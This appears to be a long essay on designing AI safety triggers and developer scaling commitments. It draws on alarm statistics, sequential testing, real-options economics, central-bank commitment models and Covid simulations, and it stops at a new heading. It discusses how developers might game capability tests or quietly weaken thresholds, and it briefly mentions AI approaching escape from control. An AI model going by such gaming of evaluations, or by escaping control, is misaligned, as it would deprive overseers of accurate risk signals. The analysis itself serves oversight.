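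Engineers at chemical plants and refineries use both devices, and call the gap between the lines a deadband and the confirmation rule a delay-timer. Adnan, Izadi and Chen (2011), in *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems*, derived the detection delay for each by treating the alarm as a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on its present one. They checked their formula for two, three and four readings in a row against simulations and found almost no difference. Their averages include cases in which the alarm was already on by mistake when the fault began. In the worked example, a trigger with lines at 55 and 45 would be on half the time at a true risk of 50, so including such cases would make it look quicker than it is. The figures here therefore assume that the safeguards are off at the start.

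The table compares five rules on the same example. Under the last rule, the developer averages four independent tests at each review, which halves the error.

| Rule | Average reviews until a flip, true risk steady at 50 | Average reviews to detect a jump to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| One line at 50, one reading | 2 | 1.0 |
| One line at 50, two readings in a row | 6 | 2.1 |
| Lines at 55 and 45, one reading | 6.3 | 1.2 |
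| Lines at 55 and 45, two readings in a row | 46 | 2.6 |
| Lines at 55 and 45, average of four tests | 44 | 1.0 |

Using separate entry and exit lines is about as steady as requiring two readings at a single line, and it detects the jump almost a full review sooner. Averaging four tests is nearly as steady as the slowest rule and avoids its delay, but it takes four times as much testing. A developer that can run the extra tests and make their errors independent has little reason to wait a quarter for confirmation.

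Watching many indicators at once makes false alarms harder to control. *Output-Only Identification and Spectral Monitoring of Coupled Feedback Networks* (2026) simulated a monitor that checked 20 network links across 151 overlapping data windows. A single comparison would exceed the cutoff by chance about 1% of the time, but the false-alarm rate was 0.90 per run. Raising the cutoff and requiring more confirming readings in a row cut the rate to 0.10, but the monitor then missed 18 of 40 real changes within the simulated time, while the loosest rule missed none. A developer tracking ten dangers has a milder version of this problem. If each of ten independent indicators flips by chance once in 46 reviews, one of them will flip about every five reviews.

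### Fast entry and slow exit

Adnan and colleagues' model allows the number of readings needed to raise an alarm to differ from the number needed to clear it. If a single reading above 55 switches the safeguards on, but it takes four in a row below 45 to switch them off, the average wait for exit is 1/p + 1/p² + 1/p³ + 1/p⁴ readings, where p is now the chance that a reading falls below 45.

If the true risk has fallen to 35, p is 97.7 percent and exit takes about 4.2 reviews, just above the minimum of four. If the risk is still 50, p is 15.9 percent and the average wait is about 1,900 reviews, or more than four centuries. The rule therefore distinguishes a large fall in risk from noise very well.

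It works less well when risk falls only moderately. At a true risk of 45, half of all readings fall below the line, and exit takes an average of 30 reviews, or seven and a half years. A developer willing to lift the safeguards at that risk should therefore set the exit line higher. Moving the line to 50 cuts the average wait to 6.3 reviews, but a model whose true risk is still 50 would then exit after 30 reviews on average, instead of practically never.

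Fast entry also makes a mistaken entry nearly permanent. A model with a true risk of 50 will produce a reading above 55 after about a year and a half on average, and with the exit line at 45, the safeguards will then stay in place for as long as anyone uses the model. If the required action were a pause, one reading that was high by chance could stop a company indefinitely unless the rule made exit easier.

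### When errors repeat

All these figures assume that each error is independent of the last. Successive tests of an AI model often share questions, graders and prompting methods, so whatever distorted one score may distort the next. Tulsyan and Gopaluni (2019), in *Univariate model-based deadband alarm design for nonlinear processes*, point out that standard methods for designing industrial alarms also assume independence, and assume that the process isn't drifting. They developed a way to set the two limits without either assumption, by modelling how each value depends on earlier ones and then minimising false and missed alarms. Fitting such a model would require a long series of comparable tests, which few AI developers have.

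A correlation of 0.5 between successive errors badly weakens a confirmation rule. In the worked example, a false reading above 55 would be followed by another 39 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent if the errors were independent. Correlation also makes averaging less effective. If the errors in the four tests had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the average would have a standard deviation of 4.0 instead of 2.5, and the expected wait for a flip would fall from 44 reviews to about 10. With a correlation of 1, averaging in extra tests would not reduce the error at all.

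Yet correlated errors can make a trigger look steadier. With a single line at 50, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the expected number of flips in five years from 9.5 to 6.3. The status changes less often because the errors last longer, so the trigger also stays wrong for longer. Few flips are therefore poor evidence that the readings are accurate.

Hospital records also suggest that some unwanted readings persist. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* describes 316,688 alarms from 6,701 trauma patients over a year. A two-second delay would have removed about 25 percent of them, and a five-second delay would have removed 49 percent. The rest lasted longer than five seconds, either because the patient was in trouble or because a fault, such as a loose sensor, did not correct itself. Waiting cannot distinguish between those two cases, but checking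 a different sensor might. The equivalent for an AI model is having a second team test it with new questions and its own prompting methods.

### Wald's sequential test

A fixed-length test produces a verdict even when the score is close. The statistician Abraham Wald devised a test with a third possible result, which is to keep testing. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that, among tests with the same error rates, this one needs the fewest observations on average to choose between two stated possibilities.

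The tester begins by naming a value that would clearly be safe and one that would clearly be dangerous. In the invented case of the biology test, these might be true rates of 65 and 75 percent correct answers. After each question, the tester updates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the answers so far would be from a dangerous model than from a safe one. A correct answer multiplies the ratio by 0.75/0.65, or about 1.15, and a wrong answer multiplies it by 0.25/0.35, or about 0.71. If α is the tolerable chance of a false alarm and β the tolerable chance of a miss, the two boundaries are approximately:

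- impose the safeguards when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α
- clear the model when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α)

With α at 10 percent and β at 1 percent, the boundaries are 9.9 and 1/90. After 100 questions, a model with 75 or more correct answers gets the safeguards and one with 60 or fewer is cleared. Any score in between leads to more questions. After 200 questions the boundary scores are 146 and 130, so the scores of 142 in March and 138 in June would both have led to more testing. Even the year's three scores combined, 422 out of 600, lie between the boundaries for that total. Testing may never settle the status of a model so close to the middle, so the policy needs a limit on testing and a default status. It makes sense to keep the present status for a model already in use and to assume that a new one is dangerous.

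On average, this test needs about 96 questions if the model is dangerous and 154 if it is safe. A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs about 262. If the model's true rate is exactly 70 percent, the test needs about 215 questions on average. It classifies such a model as dangerous nearly two-thirds of the time because the boundary for imposing safeguards is closer to the starting point than the boundary for clearing the model.

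That imbalance comes from how bad each error is. *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) gives the example of a missed collision that is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so by the F/(F + M) rule the alarm should sound once the chance of a collision exceeds one in eleven. Setting the miss rate at one-tenth of the false-alarm rate, as above, roughly applies the same ratio. An exact solution for a sequential test would also count the loss from further testing, and would choose the boundaries that minimise the expected total loss from errors and testing.

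Stricter standards for misses mainly lengthen testing for safe models. Lowering β from 1 percent to 0.1 percent raises the average number of questions from 154 to about 238 for a safe model, but only from 96 to 99 for a dangerous one. This suits a safety trigger because the extra testing delays permission much more than protection. The boundaries also limit a developer's ability to pick results. A developer who can repeat an ordinary test until a model scores below the line will eventually succeed if the true value is close to the line. Wald designed the boundaries for checking the total after every answer, so repeated checks don't inflate the error rates.

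Wald's test ends once it reaches a decision, but a developer has to keep monitoring a model whose abilities may change. In 1954 E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge introduced a method for continuous monitoring called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. The tester adds each reading's difference from a reference value to a running total, resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative, and acts when it passes a limit. In the worked example, a reference value of 55 and a limit of 6 give a false alarm roughly once in 50 reviews and detect a jump to 60 in about two reviews, compared with 2.6 for the two-in-a-row rule. CUSUM detects the jump sooner because it uses the size of each reading, whereas the two-in-a-row rule treats 56 and 75 the same. One reading of 62 is enough to pass the CUSUM limit, and so are consecutive readings of 58 and 59.

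### Sunk costs and Dixit's model

Separate entry and exit lines can be useful even when measurements contain no noise. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, studied a firm that observes its product's price perfectly and still does best with two lines. The firm pays a one-off cost k to enter a market, then earns the price P minus a running cost w each year. It can leave at a cost l, but must pay k again to return. The price follows a random walk, so its past movements don't help predict the next one.

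In Dixit's central numerical case, the running cost is 1, entry costs 4, exit is free, the interest rate is 2.5 percent and the price has a volatility of 10 percent a year. If the price were certain never to change, the firm would enter at a price of at least 1.10, which covers the running cost plus interest on the entry cost (1 + 0.025 × 4), and would leave at a price below 1.00. With the 10 percent volatility, the best entry price is 1.47 and the best exit price is 0.77, so the gap between them grows from 0.10 to 0.70.

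The reason is the value of waiting. A firm that enters at 1.10 gives up the chance to see whether the price falls next year, and cannot get its 4 back if it does. A firm that leaves at 0.99 has to pay another 4 if the price recovers. The solution treats each status as an asset that includes the option to switch to the other. When the expected price change is zero, the values of being idle and active are

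V₀(P) = B·P^β and V₁(P) = A·P^(−α) + (P − w)/r

where r is the interest rate. The power terms are the values of the options, and α and β come from r and the volatility (they are 1.79 and 2.79 in the central case, and have nothing to do with the error rates in Wald's test). At the entry price, V₁ must exceed V₀ by exactly k, and at the exit price it must fall short by exactly l. The two curves must also have the same slope at both prices, or the firm could gain by moving a line slightly. Those four conditions determine A, B and the two prices.

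Dixit found that even small sunk costs produce a substantial gap. When costs are small, exit is free and w is 1, the gap is approximately 2(3σ²k/4)^(1/3), where σ is the volatility. Because of the cube root, dividing the entry cost by 100, from 4 to 0.04, only reduces the gap from 0.70 to about 0.13. Without uncertainty, the gap at the lower cost would be 0.001.

*Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, which covers a broader class of price processes, confirms that the gap tends to widen as sunk costs rise, but finds that the effect of more volatility depends on how the price moves. More persistent shocks make well-established firms more likely to leave. This matters when risk assessments keep reversing, because a firm can wait out a fall in price that it expects to be temporary, whereas in a random walk a fall is no more likely to reverse than to continue.

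For an AI developer, the sunk cost might be the work of building a filter, training reviewers and moving customers to a new system. Dixit's logic supports keeping safeguards through a modest fall in risk, because a developer that removes them may have to pay to restore them later. But it also supports delaying safeguards until their benefit is well above their cost. Waiting too long may then cause irreversible harm, whereas a firm that enters a market too late loses some profit.

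### Irreversible harm

Pindyck (2001) modelled both kinds of irreversibility together in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*. In his example, a government can adopt a policy against pollution now or wait ten years to learn how harmful the pollution is. Adopting the policy costs an unrecoverable $2 billion. Each ton of pollutant causes $20 of damage a year at first, and after ten years it will cause either $10 or $30 a year, with equal probability. The pollutant decays by 2 percent a year. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours acting at once, since the expected benefit is $2.5 billion.

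Comparing action now with action later gives the opposite answer. Waiting saves an expected $1.330 billion in policy costs, because the policy might turn out to be unnecessary, and adds $1.243 billion in expected damage, so waiting is better by about $87 million. If the pollutant decays by 1 percent a year instead of 2, the damage lasts longer, the expected damage from waiting rises to $1.492 billion, and the government should act now. It should also act now if decay stays at 2 percent but reversing the policy later would recover 90 percent of its cost. In a second model, the government can act at any time. At that model's base level of uncertainty, it should wait until the expected benefit is more than twice the cost.

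The effect of recoverable costs applies fairly directly to AI triggers. A developer can switch off an extra filter and save most of what it would have cost to keep running, so it should impose the filter early. It should wait longer before pausing, because it may never recover what it loses to competitors.

One of Pindyck's results seems to weaken the case for caution. When the possible damage widens from $10 or $30 to $0 or $40, with the same average, the advantage of waiting grows to $506 million, and it is still $341 million with the slower decay. This is because a government that waits will adopt the policy anyway if the damage proves high. Waiting helps only if the damage proves low, so only the good outcome affects the decision.

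But this result depends on how harm builds up in Pindyck's model. Ten more years of pollution add a limited amount of damage, and adopting the policy then stops further emissions. If an AI model's weights are stolen, safeguards adopted afterwards can't bring them back, so the chance of such a loss during the wait should be included in the cost of waiting. In Pindyck's base case, a 1 percent chance of an additional loss worth about $9 billion today would cancel the $87 million advantage of waiting.

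Economists disagree about whether the environmental effect is usually larger than the economic one. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* finds that sunk policy costs lead to later action, while lasting damage leads to earlier action. Charles Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, writes that the economic effect is often larger, and re-examines that result for the case of an avoidable tipping point that sets off irreversible damage. Whether an irreversible harm justifies an early trigger therefore depends on how likely the harm is during the wait, how large it would be, and how much of the safeguard's cost the developer could recover.

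Where that comparison favours early action, a developer facing a small chance of an unrecoverable loss should set the entry line at or below the level of risk at which the safeguards become worth their cost, and the exit line lower still. Dixit's firm, by contrast, enters at 1.47 and leaves at 0.77, on either side of its running cost of 1.

### The size of the buffer

The analysis so far covers when a developer should respond to a given level of risk. If a model's abilities are growing, the developer must also respond early enough to finish installing safeguards before the model reaches the danger level. The required distance between the early-warning line and the danger level is calculated from a worst case.

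Measure ability on a logarithmic scale, so that growth by a constant factor each year becomes a straight line with slope g. At one review, a model is just below the early-warning line. The developer won't discover that it has crossed until the next review, a time T later, and then needs a further time L to install the safeguards. Ability rises by g(T + L) in the meantime. The first reading may also have understated the model's ability. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of σ on the same logarithmic scale, and z is the number of standard deviations the developer wants to guard against, the buffer b must satisfy

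b ≥ g(T + L) + zσ

A z of 1.64 allows a 5 percent chance that the error is larger than the margin for it.

The growth term alone can be large. Effective compute is roughly the amount of computation a model would have needed without improvements in training methods. Suppose it grows ninefold a year, the baseline in an illustration in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Then g is ln 9, or about 2.2. With reviews every six months and three months to install safeguards, the growth term is 2.2 × 0.75 = 1.65, or a factor of about 5.2. If effective compute grows 81-fold a year, the same illustration's figure for twice the rate of progress, the factor rises to 27, because doubling g squares it.

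| Time between reviews | Buffer for growth at 9× a year | Buffer for growth at 81× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.1× | 4.3× |
| 3 months | 3× | 9× |
| 6 months | 5.2× | 27× |
| 12 months | 15.6× | 243× |

The table assumes three months for installation and no measurement error. More frequent reviews help a great deal, but because installation takes time, even continuous testing would leave a factor of 1.7 at the slower pace and 3 at the faster one. Building the safeguards before they are needed reduces L, and halting further training at the early-warning line stops most of the growth during L.

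If one standard deviation of measurement error is a factor of 1.5, guarding against 1.64 standard deviations nearly doubles the required buffer, from 5.2 to about 10. A sixfold buffer, the size that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) aimed for, would leave almost no room for measurement error with these review and installation times, and would last about five months at 81-fold growth. Testing after each fixed increase in effective compute, instead of after a fixed time, would keep the growth between tests constant however fast compute grows.

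The same calculation works for METR's time horizons. If horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of 4.8 in nine months. ErnestScribbler's check found that the measured horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, and multiplying the two factors gives a buffer of about 11. A developer that considered a horizon of 100 hours dangerous would therefore need to set its early-warning line at about 9 hours. If the safeguards took effect only at 50 hours, horizons would reach the dangerous level within four months, even with perfect measurements.

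Forecast reversals affect the formula through g. Even when an observed ability decides when the trigger fires, the size of the buffer depends on how fast that ability will grow before the next review. If the developer recalculated the buffer each time forecasts changed, the early-warning line would move back and forth with them. A buffer based on the fastest plausible pace would need fewer changes, but the trigger would fire early if progress turned out slower. At ninefold growth, a buffer of 27 would start the safeguards nine months before a buffer of 5.2 would. Whether that is too early depends on what the safeguards cost.

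Confirmation rules also require a larger buffer. If the developer needs two six-monthly readings in a row before acting, the worst case spans two review intervals. The required factor rises from 5.2 to 15.6 at the slower pace, and from 27 to 243 at the faster one. A second test within days of the first would add far less to the buffer, but it would be useful as confirmation only if it did not repeat the first test's errors.

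A gap between entry and exit lines cannot supply this margin. Suppose the true risk in the worked example rises through 50 at 2.5 points a quarter instead of staying there. A single line at 50 now produces about 2.4 status changes, including the one that should happen, because the risk is soon too far above the line for noise to push the estimate back below it. Raising the entry line to 55 to prevent the extra changes would delay the safeguards by about two quarters. Lowering the exit line would neither delay the safeguards nor start them sooner, since it has no effect until they are on. When risk is rising, the designer therefore has to set the entry line far enough below the danger level first, and can then use hysteresis to decide how far risk must fall before the safeguards come off.

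## Models of commitment: when a threshold may be changed

The models so far assume that a developer keeps its original rule. But a developer can raise the entry line the week before an AI model crosses it, and then neither hysteresis nor a buffer zone helps. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in central banks, which promise low inflation and are later tempted to break the promise.

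### Time inconsistency

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a policymaker who makes the best choice at every moment can end up worse off than one bound by a rule. One of its examples is a flood plain where, ideally, nobody would build. Once people have built houses there, the government's best choice is to protect them with costly dams and levees. People who foresee this build there, and the government pays for dams and levees that a ban on building would have made unnecessary.

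By the time the government in this example decides whether to build the levees, people have already made the choices that its refusal was supposed to influence. This problem arises even though the government isn't shortsighted and its goals never change. The best plan is often not consistent in Kydland and Prescott's sense, which requires each step to still be the best one when the time comes to take it, taking past decisions as given.

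Suppose a developer promises in January to pause training if a model becomes dangerous before its safeguards are ready. The promise helps immediately because managers who fear a pause will fund the security team. In December the model becomes dangerous and the safeguards aren't ready. The promise can no longer affect the past year's security budget, and a pause would cost $2 billion in lost sales. If the company values the risk of continuing at less than that, it will rewrite the promise. Managers who foresaw this in January had little reason to fund the security team, so the company may end up with neither the safeguards nor the pause.

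An amendment made for this reason can look just like one made because the developer learned something. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the developer would have written the exception into the rule in January if somebody had described the circumstances. It would probably have made an exception for leaked test questions, but it would not have made one for the expense of pausing, which it already knew about.

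### The escape clause

An unbreakable rule would remove the temptation, but it would also hold when the test was faulty. Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) describes a compromise. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, and keeps the power to dismiss the banker, though using that power brings the government a fixed loss. In ordinary conditions, this loss is larger than the government's gain from dismissal would be, so the banker can keep to the strict policy. In an extreme shock, the gain would be larger than the loss, so the banker relaxes the policy just enough that the government never has to carry out the dismissal.

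Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, worked out a similar model for a government that has promised a fixed exchange rate. It devalues when

(α − γ)(φ + k + u)² > c

Here u is the size of the shock, k is the standing temptation to devalue, φ is the devaluation that people already expect, and c is the fixed penalty for breaking the promise. The weights α and γ measure how much harm the same pressure does when the rate is fixed and when the government is free to act, respectively. If c is zero, the promise does not constrain the government. If c is very large, the government keeps the promise through any crisis. For values in between, it devalues only after large shocks.

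The penalty for departing from the rule has to fall on whoever makes the decision. Obstfeld's example is a salary cut for the policymaker, with the money going to the public budget. A loss that society as a whole bears doesn't by itself lead the policymaker to depart from the rule at the right times. Damage to public trust in AI companies as a group is therefore a poor deterrent for an AI developer.

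Expectations can also defeat the design, because φ is on the same side of the formula as the shock. Workers who expect a devaluation ask for higher wages, which cause unemployment unless the government devalues. In one of Obstfeld's numerical examples, the same cost c allows three outcomes. In the best, the government devalues in about 13 percent of periods, and society does somewhat better than under a permanently fixed rate. In the other two, it devalues in about 83 and 99 percent of periods, and society does much worse.

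The same thing could happen to a developer. If its staff and rivals expect it to waive a pause, the staff won't hurry to build safeguards and the rivals won't slow down, so pausing would hurt the developer more and a waiver would become more likely. Obstfeld's figures come from a simple model of wages and exchange rates, so they can't be used to estimate how often this would happen in AI.

Harsher consequences for departing from a commitment also have a drawback. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) argue in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* that the consequences of reneging are a key reason policymakers avoid strong commitments. AI developers' policies fit this pattern, though developers may have other reasons for weak promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave eight of twelve developers 25 percent or less for their commitment to halt development when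 safeguards fall short, and none scored above 50 percent.

### Designing an amendment rule

An amendment rule can make any change to a threshold difficult, whatever its size, but less difficult when the reason is good. It can start by listing the permitted grounds for loosening a threshold, such as leaked test questions, a test that every new model passes, or evidence that an ability does less harm than people assumed. The list would not include the cost of complying.

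Stated grounds for changing a threshold help only if somebody can judge them. *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (Lohmann, 2003) argues that the penalty for breaking a commitment comes from the audience watching it. Germany's Bundesbank announced a money supply target every year from 1973 and regularly missed it. It explained each miss to economists, banks and unions, who understood the reasons, and its reputation didn't suffer. Voters can impose a much larger penalty, but they can't tell whether a departure is justified. The ideal audience has both expertise and power. Outside AI experts can often judge a developer's reasons, but most can do little if those reasons are bad.

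Requiring approval from someone other than the developer adds that power. Lohmann describes how Germany's regional governments, which controlled the second house of parliament, could obstruct changes to the central bank's legal status. In 1957 and 1992, the national government got roughly the reforms it wanted, but only after delay and political damage. A company's own board is a weaker check, since a pause hurts the company it runs. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)* (2024) goes further by letting government AI safety institutes decide when AI is too close to escaping control. One reader objected that this leaves the crucial details for later.

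Publishing a commitment protects it less than it may seem to, because developers often change commitments without clearly explaining how. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' frameworks and compared the changes with the developers' accounts of them. For 64 percent of material changes, developers didn't tell readers what had changed and in which direction. For 30 percent, they didn't mention even the general subject. Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them, and developers left weakenings unexplained more often than strengthenings (70 percent against 52 percent).

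The exact percentages are uncertain because an AI system did the first round of coding, Zhu individually reviewed about a third of the results, and no second person coded independently. The case for fuller disclosure doesn't depend on the exact figures. California already requires developers to justify material changes, but a justification can leave out half of what changed. Zhu recommends requiring a list of every changed commitment. A marked-up copy would also show every change, although readers would have to work out which ones matter.

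A delay can stop an amendment from helping the model that prompted it. The rule could apply a looser threshold only to models whose training begins after the developer publishes the change. In the invented case, raising the entry line from 70 to 75 in June would then have no effect on the current model, and its September score of 71 would still cross the line. A six-month waiting period is weaker, because the developer could hold the model back until the new line took effect. But the developer would then lose six months of sales, which is the kind of fixed cost the escape-clause model requires.

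*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a stricter version, in which devices on AI chips would hold their owner to a set of rules for a fixed period. Even the owner could not cancel the rules. Owners would renew some time before the period ended, so others would have warning if an owner did not renew.

Any such lock also binds a developer that has discovered a real fault in its rule. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) studies how much freedom to leave a central bank that knows things about the economy that outsiders don't. Developers know more about their models than anyone else, so removing all their discretion would waste useful information. A reasonable compromise is to let them tighten a threshold immediately on their own judgement but require the full procedure to loosen it.

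### Karnofsky's case for if-then commitments

Scaling commitments tied to a capability threshold are also called if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea in 2023, made the case for them in a 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper. At the time, three companies had published detailed policies of this kind and sixteen had said they would.

Karnofsky expected the first thresholds to need revision, so he called the work "experimenting and prototyping" and sketched a timetable. Voluntary commitments would spread for a year or two, standards and outside audits would follow, and governments would then regulate based on what had proved practical. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Later that year, in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky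 (2024) argued that releasing early and iterating might be the best way to reduce risk fast enough.

Karnofsky later joined Anthropic and led the February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed the company's implied promise to pause unilaterally. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), which gives his personal views, he says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first policy if he had thought that loosening it later would look dishonourable. This is the effect Cukierman and colleagues describe. He wants it to "be hard to change good policies for bad reasons" without making every change hard.

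Critics in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that a promise the company can change at any time is not a commitment, and that people had relied on this one when choosing their careers. Karnofsky answered that the revision had taken a year of effort and that he had seen few specific accounts of who had relied on what. A year of effort is substantial, but most outsiders had no say in the outcome, so it gave them little to rely on. The principle also doesn't settle who decides which reasons are bad.

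### Pausing while rivals continue

The argument against pausing alone is that the level of risk depends on every leading developer. If the most careful developer stops while the others continue, it loses revenue, staff and influence, and less careful companies take the lead. Karnofsky adds that a developer may lose the ability to show that its models are safe long before it can persuade anyone else that they are dangerous. A pause in that "grey zone" could look like a false alarm.

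The strength of this argument depends on how large the developer's lead is, how much less careful its rivals are, and how those rivals and governments would react. Every developer can also make the argument at once, since each can regard itself as the careful one. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, accept that the problem is real, but they think a pause would have been a credible warning that might have spurred others to act. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), when one company lowers its standards, the market gives the others an incentive to follow.

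One reply is to make the commitment conditional. METR's 2023 proposal would let a developer continue if it believed its rivals posed unacceptably high risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. OpenAI's framework also has a clause about rivals. A clause like METR's discourages a developer from departing from its commitment, but Williams and Freund warn that it also tempts the developer to argue that continuing adds only a little risk.

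Each developer can also promise to pause only if the others do. Suppose two developers both prefer pausing together to racing together, but each would most like to race while the other pauses. Neither will pause alone, yet both can safely sign a binding conditional promise, because it requires nothing of either unless the other has signed. The hardware proposal would let them verify each other's signatures.

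This fails if a rival prefers a race to a joint pause. Karnofsky thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat anyone else's pause as an opportunity, which suggests they would refuse to sign. A law can still bind those within its jurisdiction. The Carnegie Endowment's paper already said that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that regulation and probably international coordination would be necessary. Williams and Freund apply this to Anthropic, arguing that a company that gives collective action as its reason for not pausing should be pushing harder for strong regulation.

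### Behaviour near a known line

Developers may change their behaviour before a threshold applies to them. In Kydland and Prescott's work, the effect of an investment tax credit depends on the credit firms expect in later years. Similarly, if a law required a permit for training runs begun after 1 January, a developer might rush to start one in December. A law that also covered runs still in progress on that date would remove most of the advantage of starting early.

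Developers could also avoid a compute threshold by splitting training across several models. Under a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer could train two specialised models with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP each and offer them as one product. A regulator could add up the computation used for all the models in a product, but it would then have to define "product", and developers could structure what they sell to avoid that definition too.

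Capability thresholds give developers an incentive to weaken the tests. A developer can put less effort into drawing out a model's best performance, or choose the more favourable reading of an ambiguous result. Karnofsky reports feeling "an enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to declare that models lacked the abilities that would have required a pause, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. He was arguing for removing the pause, but his account of the incentive is first-hand. His remedy was to drop the automatic pause so that the company could report risks more honestly. The alternative is to keep it and have the tests run by someone who wouldn't lose anything from a pause.

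*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that developers honour the commitments people would have written years ago, such as a 2020 rule to pause if AI behaved deceptively. This responds to the worry that developers change thresholds whenever models approach them. But nobody wrote those rules at the time, so whoever reconstructs them already knows which ones would be triggered. A developer could instead report how each new model performs against every earlier version of its own thresholds. Outsiders would then see which models went without safeguards only because a threshold had been changed.

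How precisely to word the threshold is a separate choice. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) collects criticisms that developers define thresholds too loosely for them to work as triggers. For example, people could reasonably disagree about what counted as "meaningfully improved assistance" in OpenAI's 2023 policy. Pistillo proposes that standards bodies define a common set of simpler abilities that lead up to the dangerous ones. Shared measures would also help developers check whether their rivals were keeping a joint promise.

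A precise threshold is easier to verify than a loosely worded one, but it is also easier to game in advance and more likely to go out of date. A developer can reinterpret loose wording after seeing the result, which amounts to amending the threshold without approval, publication or delay.

Using both kinds of wording avoids some of these problems if judgement can only add safeguards. In the invented case, a score of 70 percent would trigger the safeguards automatically, and an outside evaluator who suspected that the developer had tuned the test could also impose them on a model that scored 66. The developer would gain less from keeping scores just below 70, but it would sometimes have to add safeguards to a harmless model.

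## Simulations of triggers in epidemics, drought and fisheries

Simulations let researchers replay the same epidemic with different triggers, which is impossible with a real one. Fisheries scientists simulate both the fish population and the data they would have about it. An operating model represents the true population, and an observation model generates the incomplete, error-prone data that scientists would collect from it. A decision rule turns those data into a catch limit, which then affects the simulated fish. Because the researchers know the true state at every step, they can count every false alarm and measure every delay. If they run several rules on the same random histories, luck explains little of the difference between the results.

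The weak point is the operating model, because it has to represent a system that nobody fully understands. *An evaluation of the implicit management procedure used for some ICES roundfish* tested the procedure behind scientific advice on Atlantic catches and showed that it could perform far from optimally when the simulation included realistic uncertainty.

### Switching distancing on and off

Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) simulated the Covid-19 epidemic in Great Britain person by person. Their paper, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, appeared on 16 March 2020 and became known as Imperial College London's Report 9. If nobody did anything, and each infected person at first infected 2.4 others on average (an R0 of 2.4), the simulation projected about 510,000 deaths and a peak need for 180,000 intensive-care beds,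 when hospitals could provide about 5,000.

The team then tried a trigger with two lines. Social distancing and school closures would start when weekly new Covid-19 patients in intensive care exceeded the entry line, and stop when they fell below the exit line. Throughout, people with symptoms would isolate and their households would quarantine. With an entry line of 100, an exit line of 50 and an R0 of 2.2, the restrictions were in force about two-thirds of the time. The table shows other entry lines for an R0 of 2.4, with the exit line at a quarter of the entry line.

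| Entry line (weekly intensive-care cases) | Peak intensive-care beds | Deaths in two years | Share of time under distancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,200 | 8,700 | 78% |
| 100 | 1,800 | 13,000 | 77% |
| 200 | 3,200 | 24,000 | 74% |
| 400 | 4,900 | 39,000 | 71% |

Raising the entry line from 60 to 400 quadrupled the peak demand for beds and saved only about seven weeks of distancing over two years. The saving is small because the share of time under distancing depends mainly on how fast cases grow and shrink. If cases grow at a rate a while distancing is off and shrink at a rate b while it is on, the climb from the exit line X to the entry line E takes ln(E/X)/a and the fall back takes ln(E/X)/b. Distancing is therefore on for a/(a + b) of the time, wherever the lines are. The small decline in distancing time in the table probably comes from immunity, since more people catch the disease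 when the entry line is higher.

In this simulation, a wider gap between the entry and exit lines made each cycle longer, so restrictions switched on and off less often. Ferguson and colleagues write that a lower exit line leads to longer periods of distancing but doesn't change the share of time under distancing, which can both be true if there are fewer periods. By the simple algebra, moving the exit line from 75 to 25 percent of the entry line would make each cycle nearly five times as long. The increase would be somewhat smaller in practice, because measures take two to three weeks to affect hospital cases. With an entry line of 400, the same move cut simulated deaths from 51,000 to 39,000.

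Starting measures early didn't always help. The team also simulated measures that lasted a fixed three months, or four for the distancing of people over 70. With an R0 of 2.2, one such package cut peak bed demand by 48 percent if it began after 100 intensive-care cases and by 75 percent if it began after 3,000, because with the early start the three months ran out before the epidemic peaked. An AI policy whose safeguards lapse after a fixed term could also expire before the risk peaks if it is triggered early.

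These numbers rest on early guesses about the virus. Ian Hall of the University of Nottingham noted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to MRC Centre for Global Infectious Disease Analysis Report 9* that nobody knew the true infection rate, so the team had to make assumptions about severity. Within days, experience in Italy and the UK had led the team to double its estimate of demand for intensive care. Even so, the trigger worked fairly well despite uncertainty about R0. Because restrictions were tied to observed cases, an entry line of 200 kept peak demand between 1,900 and 3,400 beds, well within capacity, for every R0 from 2.0 to 2.6. The share of time under distancing was less certain, ranging from 57 to 83 percent.

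### Austin's staged alerts

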